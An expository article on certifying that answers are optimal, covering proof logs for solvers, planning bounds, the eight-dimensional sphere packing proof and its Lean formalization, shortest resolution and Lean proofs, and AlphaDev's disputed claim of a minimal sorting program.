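Together these rules make up the cutting planes proof system. Its proofs can be much shorter than those in resolution, the system behind most proof logs for logical satisfiability. Resolution is one of the weak systems with no short proof that n + 1 pigeons cannot fit into n holes with at most one pigeon per hole, but Szeider (2026) notes in *PBLean* that cutting planes has one. The proof adds the n + 1 inequalities requiring each pigeon to have a hole to the n inequalities requiring each hole to have at most one pigeon, which gives the contradiction n + 1 ≤ n.

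Solvers can also leave out a derivation if the checker can find it by reverse unit propagation. The checker assumes the opposite of the new inequality and follows the forced consequences until it reaches a contradiction. This fails in the ring of five junctions because, when the checker assumes that 2 guards are enough, no single inequality forces a guard at any particular junction. *Practically Feasible Proof Logging for Pseudo-Boolean Optimization*, by Koops, Le Berre and colleagues, gives an example in which solving a linear program would not help either. The inequalities 2x + 2y + 2z + u + v ≥ 5 and 2(1 − x) + 2(1 − y) + 2(1 − z) + u + v ≥ 5 have no common solution in zeros and ones, but x = y = z = ½ with u = v = 1 satisfies both. Solvers that reason in this way therefore have to log their arithmetic explicitly.

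VeriPB has a rule for optimization problems that requires each new answer to be better than the best so far. When the solver finds a valid answer with value v for the objective to be minimized, it logs the answer. The checker confirms that the answer is valid and adds the constraint that the objective be at most v − 1. If the solver later derives a contradiction such as 0 ≥ 1, no better answer exists, so the last one in the log is optimal.

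Redundance-based strengthening, by contrast, lets the solver add an inequality that does not follow from the earlier ones. *Certified Symmetry and Dominance Breaking for Combinatorial Optimisation* (2022) explains that the solver must show that any solution violating the new inequality can be changed into one that satisfies it and all the earlier ones, without increasing the objective value. In the ring, for instance, the solver may add x₁ ≥ x₂ and justify it with a reflection that swaps junction 1 with 2 and junction 3 with 5, which maps every corridor to a corridor. If a solution has a guard at 2 and none at 1, its mirror image has a guard at 1, none at 2, and the same number of guards overall. The new inequality rules out some optimal answers, such as guards at 2, 3 and 5, but at least one remains.

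Solvers use this rule to avoid searching mirror images of the same case and to introduce abbreviations, such as a new variable that equals 1 exactly when at least three junctions have guards.

### A log from the first answer to the contradiction

The log below proves that the ring needs three guards. The checker reads the problem and numbers the five corridor requirements from 1 to 5. The solver first finds a poor answer, four guards, and then improves it. In the log, `~x5` means that junction 5 has no guard. Each operation follows the inequalities it applies to, so `1 2 +` adds inequalities 1 and 2. A real log also has a few fixed opening and closing lines.

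| Line of the log | What the checker does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| `soli x1 x2 x3 x4 ~x5;` | Confirms that guards at 1, 2, 3 and 4 cover every corridor, and demands a better answer | 6: x₁ + … + x₅ ≤ 3 |
| `soli x1 ~x2 x3 x4 ~x5;` | Does the same for guards at 1, 3 and 4 | 7: x₁ + … + x₅ ≤ 2 |
| `pol 1 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 + 2 d;` | Adds inequalities 1 to 5, divides by 2 and rounds up | 8: x₁ + … + x₅ ≥ 3 |
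| `pol 7 8 +;` | Adds inequalities 7 and 8 | 9: 0 ≥ 1 |
| `conclusion BOUNDS 3 : 9 3;` | Compares the two bounds with inequality 9 and with the best answer in the log | The minimum is 3 |

Anything follows from a contradiction, so a dishonest generator might try to end this log with a lower bound of 4. However, the contradiction depends on inequality 7, which requires the cost to be at most 2, so it proves only that the cost is at least 3. The checker therefore rejects any lower bound above the cost of the best answer in the log. The lower and upper bounds on the last line may differ, so a solver that runs out of time can still have its optimality gap certified.

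Logs can grow quickly on harder problems. Two unguarded junctions can never share a corridor, so finding the fewest guards is the same as finding the largest set of junctions with no corridors between them. Szeider certified the size of this largest set for Paley graphs, a family of networks that mathematicians construct from prime numbers. The largest set has 3 junctions in the 13-junction network and 5 in the 101-junction network, but the log grows from 35 lines to 62,924. For the larger network, the solver took 29 seconds and Szeider's checker, which works inside Lean, took 200 seconds.

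The museum version of the larger problem needs 96 guards. Linear programming alone can prove a lower bound of only 50.5, or 51 after rounding up, because half a guard at every junction meets all the requirements. The long log raises this bound to 96. The Hoffman bound, a known theorem about these networks, gives a result in between. It shows that at most √101 junctions, or 10 in whole numbers, can be left without a guard, so at least 91 guards are necessary. This short argument closes most of the gap, but raising the bound from 91 to 96 still requires the long proof.

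### What solvers get wrong and what proofs cost

Solvers do make false claims of optimality. *Efficient and Reliable Hitting-Set Computations for the Implicit Hitting Set Approach* (Ihalainen, Vandesande and colleagues, 2025) studies solvers that alternate between two tasks. The first is to find cores, which are consequences of the problem that involve only its costs, such as the fact that at least one of three particular costs is unavoidable. The second is to find the lowest-cost way to satisfy all the cores found so far. Its cost is a lower bound for the whole problem, and the solver stops when this bound reaches the cost of its best answer. If the solver misses a lower-cost way to satisfy the cores, the bound may be too high and the solver may stop too early.

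Most such solvers leave the second task to a commercial program that calculates with rounded decimals. By logging proofs, Ihalainen and colleagues found that Gurobi, a leading commercial solver, had wrongly reported optimality nine times on four problems. They also found four wrong results from Exact SCIP, which uses exact arithmetic to avoid rounding errors, so exact arithmetic alone does not guarantee a correct result.

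In the certified version, Gurobi does most of the searching. Whenever the lower bound is about to reach the objective value of the best solution found, RoundingSat, a slower solver that logs proofs, has to establish the bound again. With an hour for each of 1,786 test problems, this combination solved 746 without logging and 741 with it. Logging increased the running time by a median of 10.7 per cent, but at least doubled it for a tenth of the problems. Checking a proof took a median of 5.88 times as long as solving the problem, and the checker finished 712 of the 741 proofs within its ten-hour limit.

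Certification reduces performance by more than the percentages for logging suggest. The solver finished 951 problems when it used Gurobi alone for the second task, 210 more than the certified version with logging. Requiring a proof therefore reduces the number of solved problems by about a fifth, mainly because the solver that writes proofs is slower at finding lower bounds.

Maximum satisfiability (MaxSAT) is the problem of satisfying a list of logical conditions at the least cost, where setting certain variables to true has a cost. *Certified Branch-and-Bound MaxSAT Solving (Extended Version)* (Vandesande, Coll and Bogaerts, 2025) shows how to log the step in which a branch-and-bound solver abandons a case. In the paper's example, four variables cost 3, 5, 5 and 6 if true, and the best answer so far costs 7. The solver has tentatively made two choices. The first requires at least one of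 the first two variables to be true, and the second requires at least one of the last two to be true. Any solution consistent with both choices therefore costs at least 3 + 5 = 8, which is more than 7, so the solver can abandon the case.

To log this conclusion, the solver multiplies the two conditions by 3 and 5, adds them, and combines the sum with the requirement that the cost be at most 6. Dividing by 5 and rounding up gives the inequality that rules out making both choices. The multipliers 3 and 5 are of the same kind as in weak duality, and the solver may use them because they do not exceed the cost of any variable involved.

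Vandesande and colleagues added this kind of logging to one of the strongest MaxSAT solvers, which solved 701 competition problems without logging and 695 with it. The median overhead was 19 per cent, but for a tenth of the problems, the solver took more than 4.61 times as long. Checking the proofs was the main obstacle. The checker finished only 485 of the 695 proofs within the limits of ten hours and 64 gigabytes of memory, and the median checking time was 42.94 times the solving time. Vandesande and colleagues consider this too slow for practical use.

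Checking can be faster than this. Koops and colleagues improved both the logging and the checkers, and tested them on problems from a 2024 solver competition. For RoundingSat, logging added a median overhead of 2.7 per cent, and checking took a median of 1.43 times as long as solving and 19 times as long in the worst case. The checking times include a second check by CakePB, a program with a machine-checked proof of its own correctness. A few proofs were still too large, including one that did not fit on a 100-gigabyte disk. The problems and solvers differ from those in the MaxSAT experiment, so the figures do not measure how much the better checkers alone contributed.

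Checking time depends partly on how much detail the solver logs. Koops and colleagues also tested two versions of the solver Sat4j. One logs its arithmetic step by step, and checking its proofs took about half as long as solving in the median case. The other leaves the checker to work out most steps by propagation, and checking took 338 times as long as solving in the worst case.

The logs also helped find bugs. One bug in RoundingSat made some of its inequalities weaker than they should have been. It could not cause false answers, so checking the answers would never have exposed it, but the weaker inequalities did not match those in the log.

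Checking can also be faster than solving. *Solution Space Partitioning for Extremal Set Theory* (2026) reports a computation in extremal set theory, which studies how large a collection of sets can be under given restrictions. Producing certificates raised the total computing time from about 5 hours to 11½, but checking all 14 gigabytes of them took 33 minutes.

However, those certificates cover only the solver's reasoning within each subproblem, not the division of the original problem into subproblems. Two theorems in the paper guarantee that the method of division loses nothing, but the verifier has to trust that the program applied it correctly. If the program left out a case, the certificates would not show that the lower bound holds for that case.

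### Proving that no cheaper plan exists

In automated planning, even a small task can involve far too many situations to list. The certificates of Dold and colleagues avoid this by describing a whole set of pairs at once, each made up of a situation and the cost of reaching it. To prove that no plan costs less than B, the planner has to prove three things about the set:

1. The set contains the starting situation with cost 0.
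2. If the set contains a pair, it also contains every pair that a single further action can lead to, as long as the cost stays below B.
3. The set does not contain any goal situation with a cost below B.

No plan can have a cost below B, because it would start inside the set, could never leave it, and would have to end in a goal situation that the set does not contain.

For the room with n lights, each with its own switch, a suitable set consists of all pairs that satisfy a single linear inequality: the number of lights on is at most the cost so far. The inequality holds at the start, when all lights are off and the cost is 0. It continues to hold because each action turns on at most one light and adds 1 to the cost. Once all n lights are on, the cost must therefore be at least n. This proof needs about one short step per switch, so it avoids the exponential growth that comes from adding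 a budget to the task.

A real planner has to find a suitable set by itself. A*, the most common algorithm for optimal planning, explores situations in order of the cost so far plus an estimate of the remaining cost, and the estimate must never be too high. Dold and colleagues construct the set from records that A* already keeps. These records contain the cost of reaching each situation that A* has explored. For the other situations, the estimation method has to supply a proof that no cheaper plan passes through them. Dold and colleagues worked out such proofs for two common estimation methods.

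They calculate that logging slows A* by at most a constant factor, provided that it also slows the calculation of the estimates by at most a constant factor. This result is theoretical, and a constant factor can be large. The MaxSAT experiment also shows that a proof that is quick to log can still be slow to check, so the practical overhead for planning is still uncertain.

### Sphere packing in eight dimensions

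Duality can also prove optimality when there are infinitely many possible answers. The sphere packing problem is to arrange equal balls, without overlap, so that they leave as little space empty as possible. In eight dimensions, one very dense arrangement centres the balls on the points of the E₈ lattice. These are the points whose eight coordinates are either all whole numbers or all halfway between consecutive whole numbers, and add up to an even number. The balls fill π⁴/384 of the space, or about 25.4 per cent. This arrangement is the witness, and the lower bound on the empty space must hold for every arrangement, however irregular.

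In 2003 Henry Cohn and Noam Elkies showed that a single function can certify such a bound. *Progress in Formalizing Sphere Packing in Dimension 8* (Hariharan, Birkbeck and colleagues, 2026) states the conditions for balls of diameter 1, whose centres are at least 1 apart. The function f must be smooth, fall off rapidly with distance and not be zero everywhere. It must be zero or negative at every point at least 1 from the origin. Its Fourier transform f̂, which describes f as a combination of waves, must never be negative. If f meets these conditions, no arrangement has more than f(0)/f̂(0) balls per unit of volume.

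The proof is easiest when the centres form a lattice Λ, with a volume V for each centre. The Poisson summation formula relates the values of f on Λ to the values of f̂ on a second lattice Λ*:

Σ f(x) over all x in Λ = (1/V) · Σ f̂(y) over all y in Λ*.

Every term on the left except f(0) is zero or negative, so the left side is at most f(0). No term on the right is negative, so the right side is at least f̂(0)/V. Therefore f̂(0)/V ≤ f(0), and 1/V, the number of balls per unit of volume, is at most f(0)/f̂(0). A similar calculation covers every periodic arrangement, and periodic arrangements come arbitrarily close to the greatest possible density. As with the multipliers of a linear program, any function that meets the conditions gives a valid bound, and the hard part is finding the best one.

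For balls of diameter 1, the E₈ arrangement has exactly 16 balls per unit of volume. A function that proves it optimal must therefore satisfy f(0)/f̂(0) = 16. This requires both estimates to be equalities, so f must be zero at every nonzero point of the lattice, and f̂ at every nonzero point of Λ*. *The sphere packing problem in dimension 8* (Viazovska, 2016) constructs such a function from modular forms, which are highly symmetric functions from number theory.

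According to *A conceptual breakthrough in sphere packing* (2016), nobody had previously proved optimality in any dimension above three. Viazovska and four colleagues soon found a similar function for 24 dimensions. Finding these functions was again much harder than checking them. *A Breakthrough in Sphere Packing* (2016) reports that computers were crucial for conjecturing and finding the functions, but that the proofs can be verified with almost no computer assistance. The method is not complete, though, and in most other dimensions mathematicians do not expect any function to give a bound that exactly matches the density of the best arrangement.

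In March 2024, Sidharth Hariharan and Viazovska started a project to write the eight-dimensional proof in Lean. Gauss, an AI model from the company Math, Inc., completed it in February 2026. Gauss started with a detailed plan and about 20,000 lines of code that people had written, including the definitions and the theorem statement. In five days it expanded the code to 80,000 lines, which a later revision reduced to 60,000. In April, Hariharan and colleagues were still investigating how closely Gauss's proof followed the plan, but the theorem holds either way because Lean checked every step.

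## Checking that a proof is the shortest

David Hilbert's 1900 list of open problems has 23 entries. His notebooks contain a 24th that he never published, which the historian Rüdiger Thiele rediscovered in 2000. Hilbert asked for criteria for the simplicity of proofs and a way to prove that a given proof is the simplest possible. He thought that "under a given set of conditions there can be but one simplest proof", and suggested counting how often a proof applies basic laws such as the commutative law of addition.

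Whether a proof is the shortest depends on what counts as length and on which axioms and rules a proof may use.

### Units of length and choice of axioms

People usually measure a proof's length by counting its symbols, steps or tokens. Tokens are the units into which software splits a text, such as a name, a number or a bracket, so a long name counts the same as a short one. These measures can rank proofs differently. A proof with three very long lines is shorter in steps than one with five brief lines, but may be longer in symbols. Alekhnovich, Buss and colleagues (2000) found no fixed convention even for resolution, one of the simplest proof systems, so *Minimum Propositional Proof Length is NP-Hard to Linearly Approximate* states each time whether it is counting steps or symbols.

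The choice of axioms can matter far more than the unit. Kurt Gödel showed in 1936 that adding axioms can shorten some proofs enormously. An example is the proof of the statement "This statement has no proof in Peano arithmetic with fewer than a googolplex symbols." Peano arithmetic is the standard set of axioms for the whole numbers, and a googolplex is 1 followed by 10¹⁰⁰ zeros.

If the statement had a proof with fewer symbols, it would be false. Peano arithmetic could confirm this by checking the short proof, so Peano arithmetic would prove a contradiction. So if Peano arithmetic is consistent, the statement has no such proof and is therefore true. Peano arithmetic can still prove the statement by going through every shorter string of symbols and confirming that none is a proof, but this takes more than a googolplex symbols. If we add the axiom that Peano arithmetic is consistent, the first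 argument becomes a short formal proof of the statement.

Gödel's speed-up theorem generalizes the example. For a suitable pair of systems and any computable function f, however fast it grows, some statement has a proof of some length k in the stronger system but none of length f(k) or less in the weaker one. The statements need not refer to themselves. Harvey Friedman found one about sequences of trees (branching diagrams) that has a short proof in second-order arithmetic, which is stronger than Peano arithmetic. Its shortest proof in Peano arithmetic has length at least 2^(2^(2^…)) with a thousand 2s.

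A proof can therefore be the shortest only relative to a particular system, which is presumably part of what Hilbert meant by "a given set of conditions".

### Three steps for four clauses

In resolution, every statement is a clause, a list of variables and negated variables of which at least one must be true. The only rule takes a clause containing a variable z and another containing ¬z ("not z"), and combines everything else in them into a new clause. For example, it derives x ∨ y from x ∨ z and y ∨ ¬z. A refutation proves that a set of clauses is contradictory by deriving the empty clause, which cannot be true.

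The four clauses x ∨ y, x ∨ ¬y, ¬x ∨ y and ¬x ∨ ¬y are contradictory, because each of them rules out one of the four combinations of values for x and y. A refutation takes three steps:

1. Combine x ∨ y with x ∨ ¬y to get x.
2. Combine ¬x ∨ y with ¬x ∨ ¬y to get ¬x.
3. Combine x with ¬x to get the empty clause.

Any refutation needs at least three steps. The last step derives the empty clause, so its two premises must be a single variable and its negation. Each of the four given clauses has two entries, so the refutation must first derive both premises, which takes two steps.

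Another refutation is equally short. Resolving the two clauses that share y gives y, resolving the two that share ¬y gives ¬y, and resolving those results gives the empty clause. Hilbert was therefore wrong to expect a single simplest proof, at least if simplicity means the number of steps.

Another argument gives the same lower bound and works for larger problems. Every refutation must use all four clauses, since any three of them can be true together. For instance, setting x and y to false makes every clause except x ∨ y true. Each step combines only two clauses, so combining all four takes at least three steps. In general, if every contradictory subset of the given clauses contains at least m clauses, every refutation has at least m − 1 steps.

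Sometimes this bound is exact. With n variables, there are 2ⁿ clauses that contain every variable, either plain or negated, and they are contradictory only when all of them are present. Peitl and Szeider (2021) note in *Finding the Hardest Formulas for Resolution* that the shortest refutation has 2ⁿ⁺¹ − 1 lines. The given clauses account for 2ⁿ of these, leaving 2ⁿ − 1 steps, which equals the lower bound. The example above is the case n = 2.

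Counting clauses gives an almost useless lower bound for the problem of placing n + 1 pigeons in n holes with no two sharing a hole. The problem translates into roughly n³/2 clauses, so the count gives a lower bound of at most about n³/2 steps, but Armin Haken proved in 1985 that the length of the shortest resolution refutation grows exponentially with n.

### Trying every shorter proof

A verifier with unlimited time can check that a proof is the shortest without a certificate, by running the proof checker on every shorter string. The checker always stops, so the search eventually finishes, and if no shorter string proves the theorem, the proof is the shortest. This is why Chaitin's theorem about shortest programs does not carry over to proofs.

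If the alphabet has b symbols and the proof has length n, the number of shorter candidates is b + b² + … + bⁿ⁻¹, which is slightly more than bⁿ⁻¹ when b is large. For an alphabet of 50 symbols and a 20-symbol proof, that is about 2 × 10³² strings. At a billion checks a second, the search would take about six million billion years.

The method also requires the number of shorter candidates to be finite. Counting steps instead of symbols can break this condition, because a single step may contain a formula of any size. This isn't a problem in resolution, since n variables allow only 3ⁿ different clauses. But Samuel Buss proved in 1991 that for one standard system of first-order logic (the logic of "for all" and "there exists"), no program can decide in every case whether a formula has a proof of at most k steps. Counting tokens can cause a similar problem, because a number of any size can be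 a single token.

In some small axiom systems the number of steps is still manageable. Consider a system with two axioms:

- A → (B → A)
- (A → (B → C)) → ((A → B) → (A → C))

The letters A, B and C can stand for any formulas. The only rule, detachment, derives Y from X and X → Y. The theorem p → p looks trivial, but its shortest proof takes two detachments:

1. Put p, q → p and p for A, B and C in the second axiom. Its left side is then p → ((q → p) → p), which is a case of the first axiom, so detachment gives (p → (q → p)) → (p → p).
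2. The left side of this result is again a case of the first axiom, so a further detachment gives p → p.

One detachment is not enough to prove p → p. Neither axiom has p → p as an instance, so a proof with one detachment would need an axiom instance of the form X → (p → p), where X is also an instance of an axiom. With the first axiom, X would have to be the letter p, which is not an instance of either axiom. The second axiom cannot produce this form, because the part after its main arrow begins with an implication, A → B, where p → p has only a letter.

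A computer can continue this search because each pattern of axioms and detachments has at most one most general result, which covers the infinitely many possible substitutions. Logicians have used such exhaustive searches to find minimal proofs in small axiom systems. However, the number of patterns grows quickly, from 4 with one detachment to 16 with two, over 34 million with ten, and about 1.4 × 10¹⁶ with twenty.

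### Why a better search method cannot always help

Deciding whether a formula has a resolution refutation of at most s steps is in NP, provided that the certificate may be as long as the refutation. Kazuo Iwama proved that this problem is also NP-hard. So, as with round trips, if every true claim that a refutation is the shortest has a short certificate, then NP = coNP.

Finding a proof that is close to the shortest is also hard. Alekhnovich and colleagues proved that unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can always find a proof whose length is within a factor of 2^((log n)^(1−o(1))) of the minimum. The o(1) term shrinks to zero as n grows. For large n, the factor exceeds every fixed power of log n but stays below every fixed power of n. The result holds even if the algorithm is allowed time polynomial in the length of the shortest proof, which can be much longer than the formula. It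 applies to resolution, textbook systems of propositional logic and several other systems, whether length is measured in steps or symbols.

Their argument uses a problem that can be pictured as opening a vault with as few keys as possible, where the keyholes are wired together by ANDs and ORs. The argument translates the wiring into clauses. One clause requires the vault to stay shut, while others make it possible to derive any key, but only through a chain of m steps. A refutation reaches a contradiction by deriving enough keys to open the vault. If m is 1,000 and the vault opens either with keys A and B together or with key C alone, the refutation through C takes about 1,000 steps and the one through A and B about 2,000. The smallest number of keys that opens the vault can therefore be estimated from the length of the shortest refutation, and Irit Dinur and Shmuel Safra had shown that this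 number is hard to approximate for complicated wiring.

Alekhnovich and colleagues point out that their hardness results also hold when the task is to start from a given proof and find a shorter one, so the results still apply to a verifier that has the generator's proof.

In *Automating Resolution is NP-Hard*, Atserias and Müller (2019) proved a much stronger result for resolution. They gave a fast translation from any 3-SAT formula F to another formula G. Let r be the size of G. If F is satisfiable, G has a refutation of fewer than r^c steps. If not, G either has no refutation or only refutations of more than 2^(r^(1/d)) steps. The constants c and d can be as close as one likes to 1 and 2, respectively. For r = 10,000, the two bounds are then about 10⁴ and 10³⁰ steps. If an algorithm could refute every contradictory formula in time polynomial in the formula's size and the length of its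 shortest refutation, whether it finished early would distinguish these cases, and so P would equal NP.

The translation itself relies on claims about proof length. From F and a number s, one can write a formula REF(F, s) that is satisfiable exactly when F has a refutation with s lines. If an assignment satisfies F, then F has no refutation, and the assignment gives a short proof of this. One goes through the supposed refutation line by line, finding a true entry in each clause, and reaches a contradiction at the last clause, which has no entries. If F is contradictory, any refutation of REF(F, s) proves that every refutation of F needs more than s lines. Atserias and Müller expected such lower bounds to be hard to prove in resolution, but they could not show this for REF itself, so they used a more complicated version of it.

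The translation behind this theorem about proof search also limits certificates. Suppose that F is contradictory. The claim "G has no refutation of fewer than r^c steps" is then true by an enormous margin, and any certificate for it also certifies that F is contradictory. If every such claim had a short certificate, NP would equal coNP, so unless NP = coNP, some of these claims have none. In those cases G must be contradictory, because an assignment that satisfied G would be a short certificate that G has no refutation. So, under the same assumption, even a lower bound far below the true minimum can lack a short certificate. This is much worse than the museum problem, where some list of corridors always proves a lower bound of at least half the minimum.

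These results assume only that P ≠ NP or, for the conclusion about certificates, that NP ≠ coNP, so OpenAI's refutation of the exponential time hypothesis doesn't affect them. It does remove the basis of a result by Mertz and colleagues, cited by Atserias and Müller, that used the hypothesis to rule out somewhat slower search algorithms.

### Shortest refutations found by computer

Peitl and Szeider turned the idea behind REF into a practical method for small formulas. They encode the statement "F has a refutation with s lines" as a logical formula and give it to a satisfiability solver, starting with a small s and increasing it by one until the solver finds a solution. That solution gives the refutation, and the previous result, that no refutation with s − 1 lines exists, proves that it is the shortest. A solver can log a proof of each negative result, so an untrusted generator can use this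 method to produce a certificate in a standard format.

Peitl and Szeider used it to compute the first ten resolution hardness numbers. The m-th hardness number is the length of the shortest refutation of the hardest contradictory formula with m clauses, so computing it requires accounting for every such formula. They kept the number of candidates manageable with mathematical arguments and a search that skips equivalent formulas.

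Sidorov, van der Linden and colleagues (2026) report in *How to Discover Short, Shorter, and the Shortest Proofs of Unsatisfiability* that the method is feasible only up to about a dozen clauses. It also yields no refutation until it has found the shortest. They replaced it with a branch-and-bound search that starts from an ordinary refutation and looks for shorter ones.

Much of their gain comes from avoiding duplicates. In the example with four clauses, a refutation can derive x before ¬x or the other way round, and a naive search would treat these as different proofs. With eight or more steps, the number of orders can be very large. Sidorov and colleagues place each clause in the earliest layer where it can appear, so x and ¬x both go into the layer right after the given clauses. They prove that each set of clauses forming a refutation then has exactly one representation. Their search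 solved twice as many test formulas to optimality as the older method, and was usually at least ten times as fast where both succeeded.

The search can also stop early with a valid refutation and a valid lower bound, as Sidorov and colleagues (2024) explained in an earlier version of the paper. One of their examples is a contradictory set of seven clauses, all needed for the contradiction, with a refutation in eight steps. The clause count alone gives a lower bound of six steps, so the optimality gap at that point is two. To close it, a search has to find a refutation of six or seven steps or rule them out. But the lower bounds in this search do not come from a satisfiability solver, so there is no ready-made log for them. A verifier would have to trust the program unless someone designed a certificate format for it.

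On small random formulas, Sidorov and colleagues compared their shortest refutations with those of CaDiCaL, a leading solver, after a standard tool had deleted the steps that the conclusion does not depend on. In a quarter of the cases, CaDiCaL's refutation was still at least 50 per cent longer than the shortest one. On formulas from solver competitions, their search typically shortened refutations by 15 to 50 per cent, mostly without proving that the result was minimal. A refutation with no superfluous steps can still be far from the shortest, because the shorter one may go through clauses that the solver never derived.

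### Shortening Lean proofs with AI

Proofs that AI systems write in Lean leave even more room for improvement, because developers usually train these systems only to produce correct proofs. Seed-Prover's proof for the first problem of the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad was 4,357 lines long and had 16 times as many characters as the same proof in ordinary mathematical language. In *ProofOptimizer*, Gu, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to shorten such proofs.

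ProofOptimizer first uses a simple tool to remove steps that have no effect. The model then writes several shorter versions, Lean checks them, and the system repeats the process from the shortest valid one. Gu and colleagues trained the model without human examples. They took 145,000 machine-written proofs, had the model attempt four shorter versions of each, and retrained it on the best valid versions that were at least 20 per cent shorter. They did this three times. They also trained a version of the model by reinforcement learning, with a reward proportional to the reduction in length. This model did better on a single attempt but produced less varied proofs, so it gained less from repeated attempts.

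The system shortened proofs by an average of 87 per cent on miniF2F, a collection of competition problems, and 57 per cent on PutnamBench, a harder, university-level collection. These averages count short and long proofs equally, but the long ones shrank by a smaller percentage, so the mean length fell less, from 334 to 75 tokens (78 per cent) on miniF2F and from 1,468 to 811 (45 per cent) on PutnamBench. For the four IMO proofs that Seed-Prover's developers had released, the average reduction was 49 per cent, according to the paper's summary.

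| IMO 2025 problem | Original tokens | Tokens after shortening | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36,478 | 20,506 | 43.8% |
| 3 | 16,377 | 7,907 | 51.7% |
| 4 | 29,147 | 14,531 | 50.1% |
| 5 | 8,658 | 4,002 | 53.8% |

Each of these proofs has been checked by Lean, so its length is a reliable upper bound on the length of the shortest proof. But ProofOptimizer does not compute a lower bound, so it cannot establish that a proof is the shortest. After six rounds with 64 attempts per proof, Gu and colleagues raised the number to 1,024 for two more rounds, and the proofs became significantly shorter. So the proofs from the sixth round were not all as short as possible, and there is no reason to think that those from the eighth were.

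Shorter proofs were usually faster to check, but a few became much slower because the model had replaced an efficient argument with a short command to try all cases. When Gu and colleagues instead minimized heartbeats, Lean's measure of computing effort, these slow proofs disappeared and the resulting proofs were slightly longer.

Later systems try to balance such goals. *Lean Refactor* (2026) gives a general-purpose language model a database of rewriting strategies, and reports reductions of over 70 per cent on competition problems but just over 20 per cent on research libraries. In Lean Refactor Arena, a contest at a NeurIPS 2026 workshop, the score is the average of the percentages of tokens saved, heartbeats saved, and required Lean versions that accept the proof.

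Rao, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Par for the Proof*, cut the contest's 60 proofs from 85,453 tokens to 11,356 and scored 87.88 out of 100, spending at most $3 per problem on AI models. Milikic, Đurić and Kunčak (2026), in *Verified Proof Refactoring with Codex and Qwen*, won the open-source model track with a score of 82.18 by their own measurement. Both systems keep a new proof only if Lean accepts it and it scores higher.

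These scores also have no lower bounds. Rao and colleagues found that the score rose when the budget allowed them to check more candidates. Four runs of their system on one theorem scored between 78.49 and 82.38, so not all of them found the best possible proof.

The contest also shows how precisely a verifier must define the length measure and the rules. Rao and colleagues count tokens with Lean's own software, and on one problem their count differed from the official one by a single token, which changed the score by 2.78 points. A one-token difference can also make a claim that a proof is exactly minimal false. The system of Milikic and colleagues rejects a proof if the theorem already appears in the text before it, since the proof could otherwise just cite the theorem by name. Rao and colleagues had to exclude proofs with `sorry`, Lean's placeholder for a missing argument, because one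 of Lean's automatic tools suggests text containing `sorry` when it fails, and that text would otherwise have looked like the shortest proof available.

Proving a lower bound on the length of a Lean text is harder than proving one for a resolution refutation. A resolution step always joins two clauses, and the proof that four clauses need three steps depends on this. In Lean, a single word such as `grind` can start a search that makes a large number of inferences, so a short text may represent a very long argument. Proving a lower bound would require accounting for everything such commands can do.

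Even tiny proofs are difficult to certify in this way. One of the contest's original proofs has only four tokens, and Rao and colleagues' system stopped after 30 sessions without finding anything better. Showing that this proof is the shortest would require ruling out every text of up to three tokens. If the available libraries contain 200,000 names, those names alone form 8 × 10¹⁵ texts of three tokens. Checking them one after another at 5.7 seconds each, the system's median check time, would take over a billion years.

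## Checking that a program is the shortest or the fastest

The limits that Chaitin and Blum discovered do not rule out checking small programs. A verifier can in principle check whether a program without loops is the shortest such program by testing all the shorter ones. Someone must first decide which instructions a program may contain. A prominent claim of optimality from 2023 was false as stated because it did not specify the allowed instructions.

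### Sorting three numbers with 17 instructions

Programs that sort long lists usually break them into short pieces and pass each piece to a small routine for three, four or five numbers. In June 2023 Google DeepMind (2023) announced AlphaDev, an AI system that writes such routines one processor instruction at a time and learns by trial and error which choices work. In *Faster sorting algorithms discovered using deep reinforcement learning*, Mankowitz, Michi and colleagues reported that AlphaDev's routine for three numbers has 17 instructions, one fewer than the human-written program they compared it with. They also reported a brute-force proof that "no program shorter than 17 instructions exists for sort3", the task of sorting three numbers. The search covered roughly 10³² programs and took more than three days.

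A few weeks later Neri (2023), in *Shorter and faster than Sort3AlphaDev*, published two shorter programs.

The shorter program has 14 instructions. It puts the first two numbers in order and compares the larger one with the third. If the third is smaller, the program swaps them and jumps back to put the first two in order again. Reusing this code makes the program shorter, but it doesn't reduce the number of instructions the processor executes, which is 20 when a swap is necessary.

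AlphaDev's program has no jumps, so Mankowitz and colleagues may have meant to claim only that no shorter program without jumps exists. But Neri's other program has no jumps either, and it has 15 instructions. It compares all three pairs of inputs, combines the results into a single number, and looks that number up in a table that lists where each input belongs. The table's 24 bytes are data, so they don't add to the number of instructions, though they would count in a measure of total size.

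Mankowitz and colleagues describe programs made of three kinds of instruction: copying a value, comparing two values, and copying a value only if the last comparison had a certain result. Neri's program without jumps also uses others, such as addition with a carry. So the claim may be true of the programs the search considered, but its wording covered many more. The size of the search already suggested a restriction, because 10³² programs of 16 instructions means about 100 choices for each instruction, and the x86 processors AlphaDev wrote for offer far more.

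Others also had no way to check the search. At a billion programs a second, it could run fewer than 3 × 10¹⁴ programs in three days, so it must have ruled out nearly all of the 10³² without running them. Its conclusion is only as reliable as the rules it used to exclude them. Google DeepMind's public *AlphaDev* repository contains the sorting programs with tests and an outline of the learning method. Anyone can therefore check the witness, but the repository contains nothing for checking the lower bound.

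### A search for programs with 19 instructions

Ullrich and Hack (2024), in *Synthesis of Sorting Kernels*, first fixed the allowed instructions. In their model, the numbers to be sorted start in registers, the processor's own storage places, and a spare register holds intermediate values. The program may copy one register to another, compare two registers, copy only if the last comparison gave "less", or copy only if it gave "greater". Loading the numbers from memory and storing them back does not count.

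The shortest program for sorting three numbers was found to have 11 instructions. Three loads and three stores bring this to 17, the length of AlphaDev's program. For four numbers the minimum is 20, which nobody had established before.

With four numbers and one spare register, there are 4 × 5² = 100 possible instructions, and therefore 10³⁸ programs with 19 instructions. Ullrich and Hack's search builds programs one instruction at a time and runs each unfinished program on all 24 orderings of four different numbers. It can then discard most programs early, for the following reasons:

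- If two unfinished programs of the same length leave the same values in the registers for every ordering, they can be completed in the same ways, so the search keeps only one.
- If a program has overwritten the last copy of a number, it can no longer sort the list.
- The search calculates in advance how many instructions it takes to sort each ordering on its own. If one ordering needs more instructions than remain, the program cannot succeed.
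- Comparing registers 1 and 2 gives the same information as comparing 2 and 1, with "less" and "greater" exchanged, so one of these comparisons is enough.

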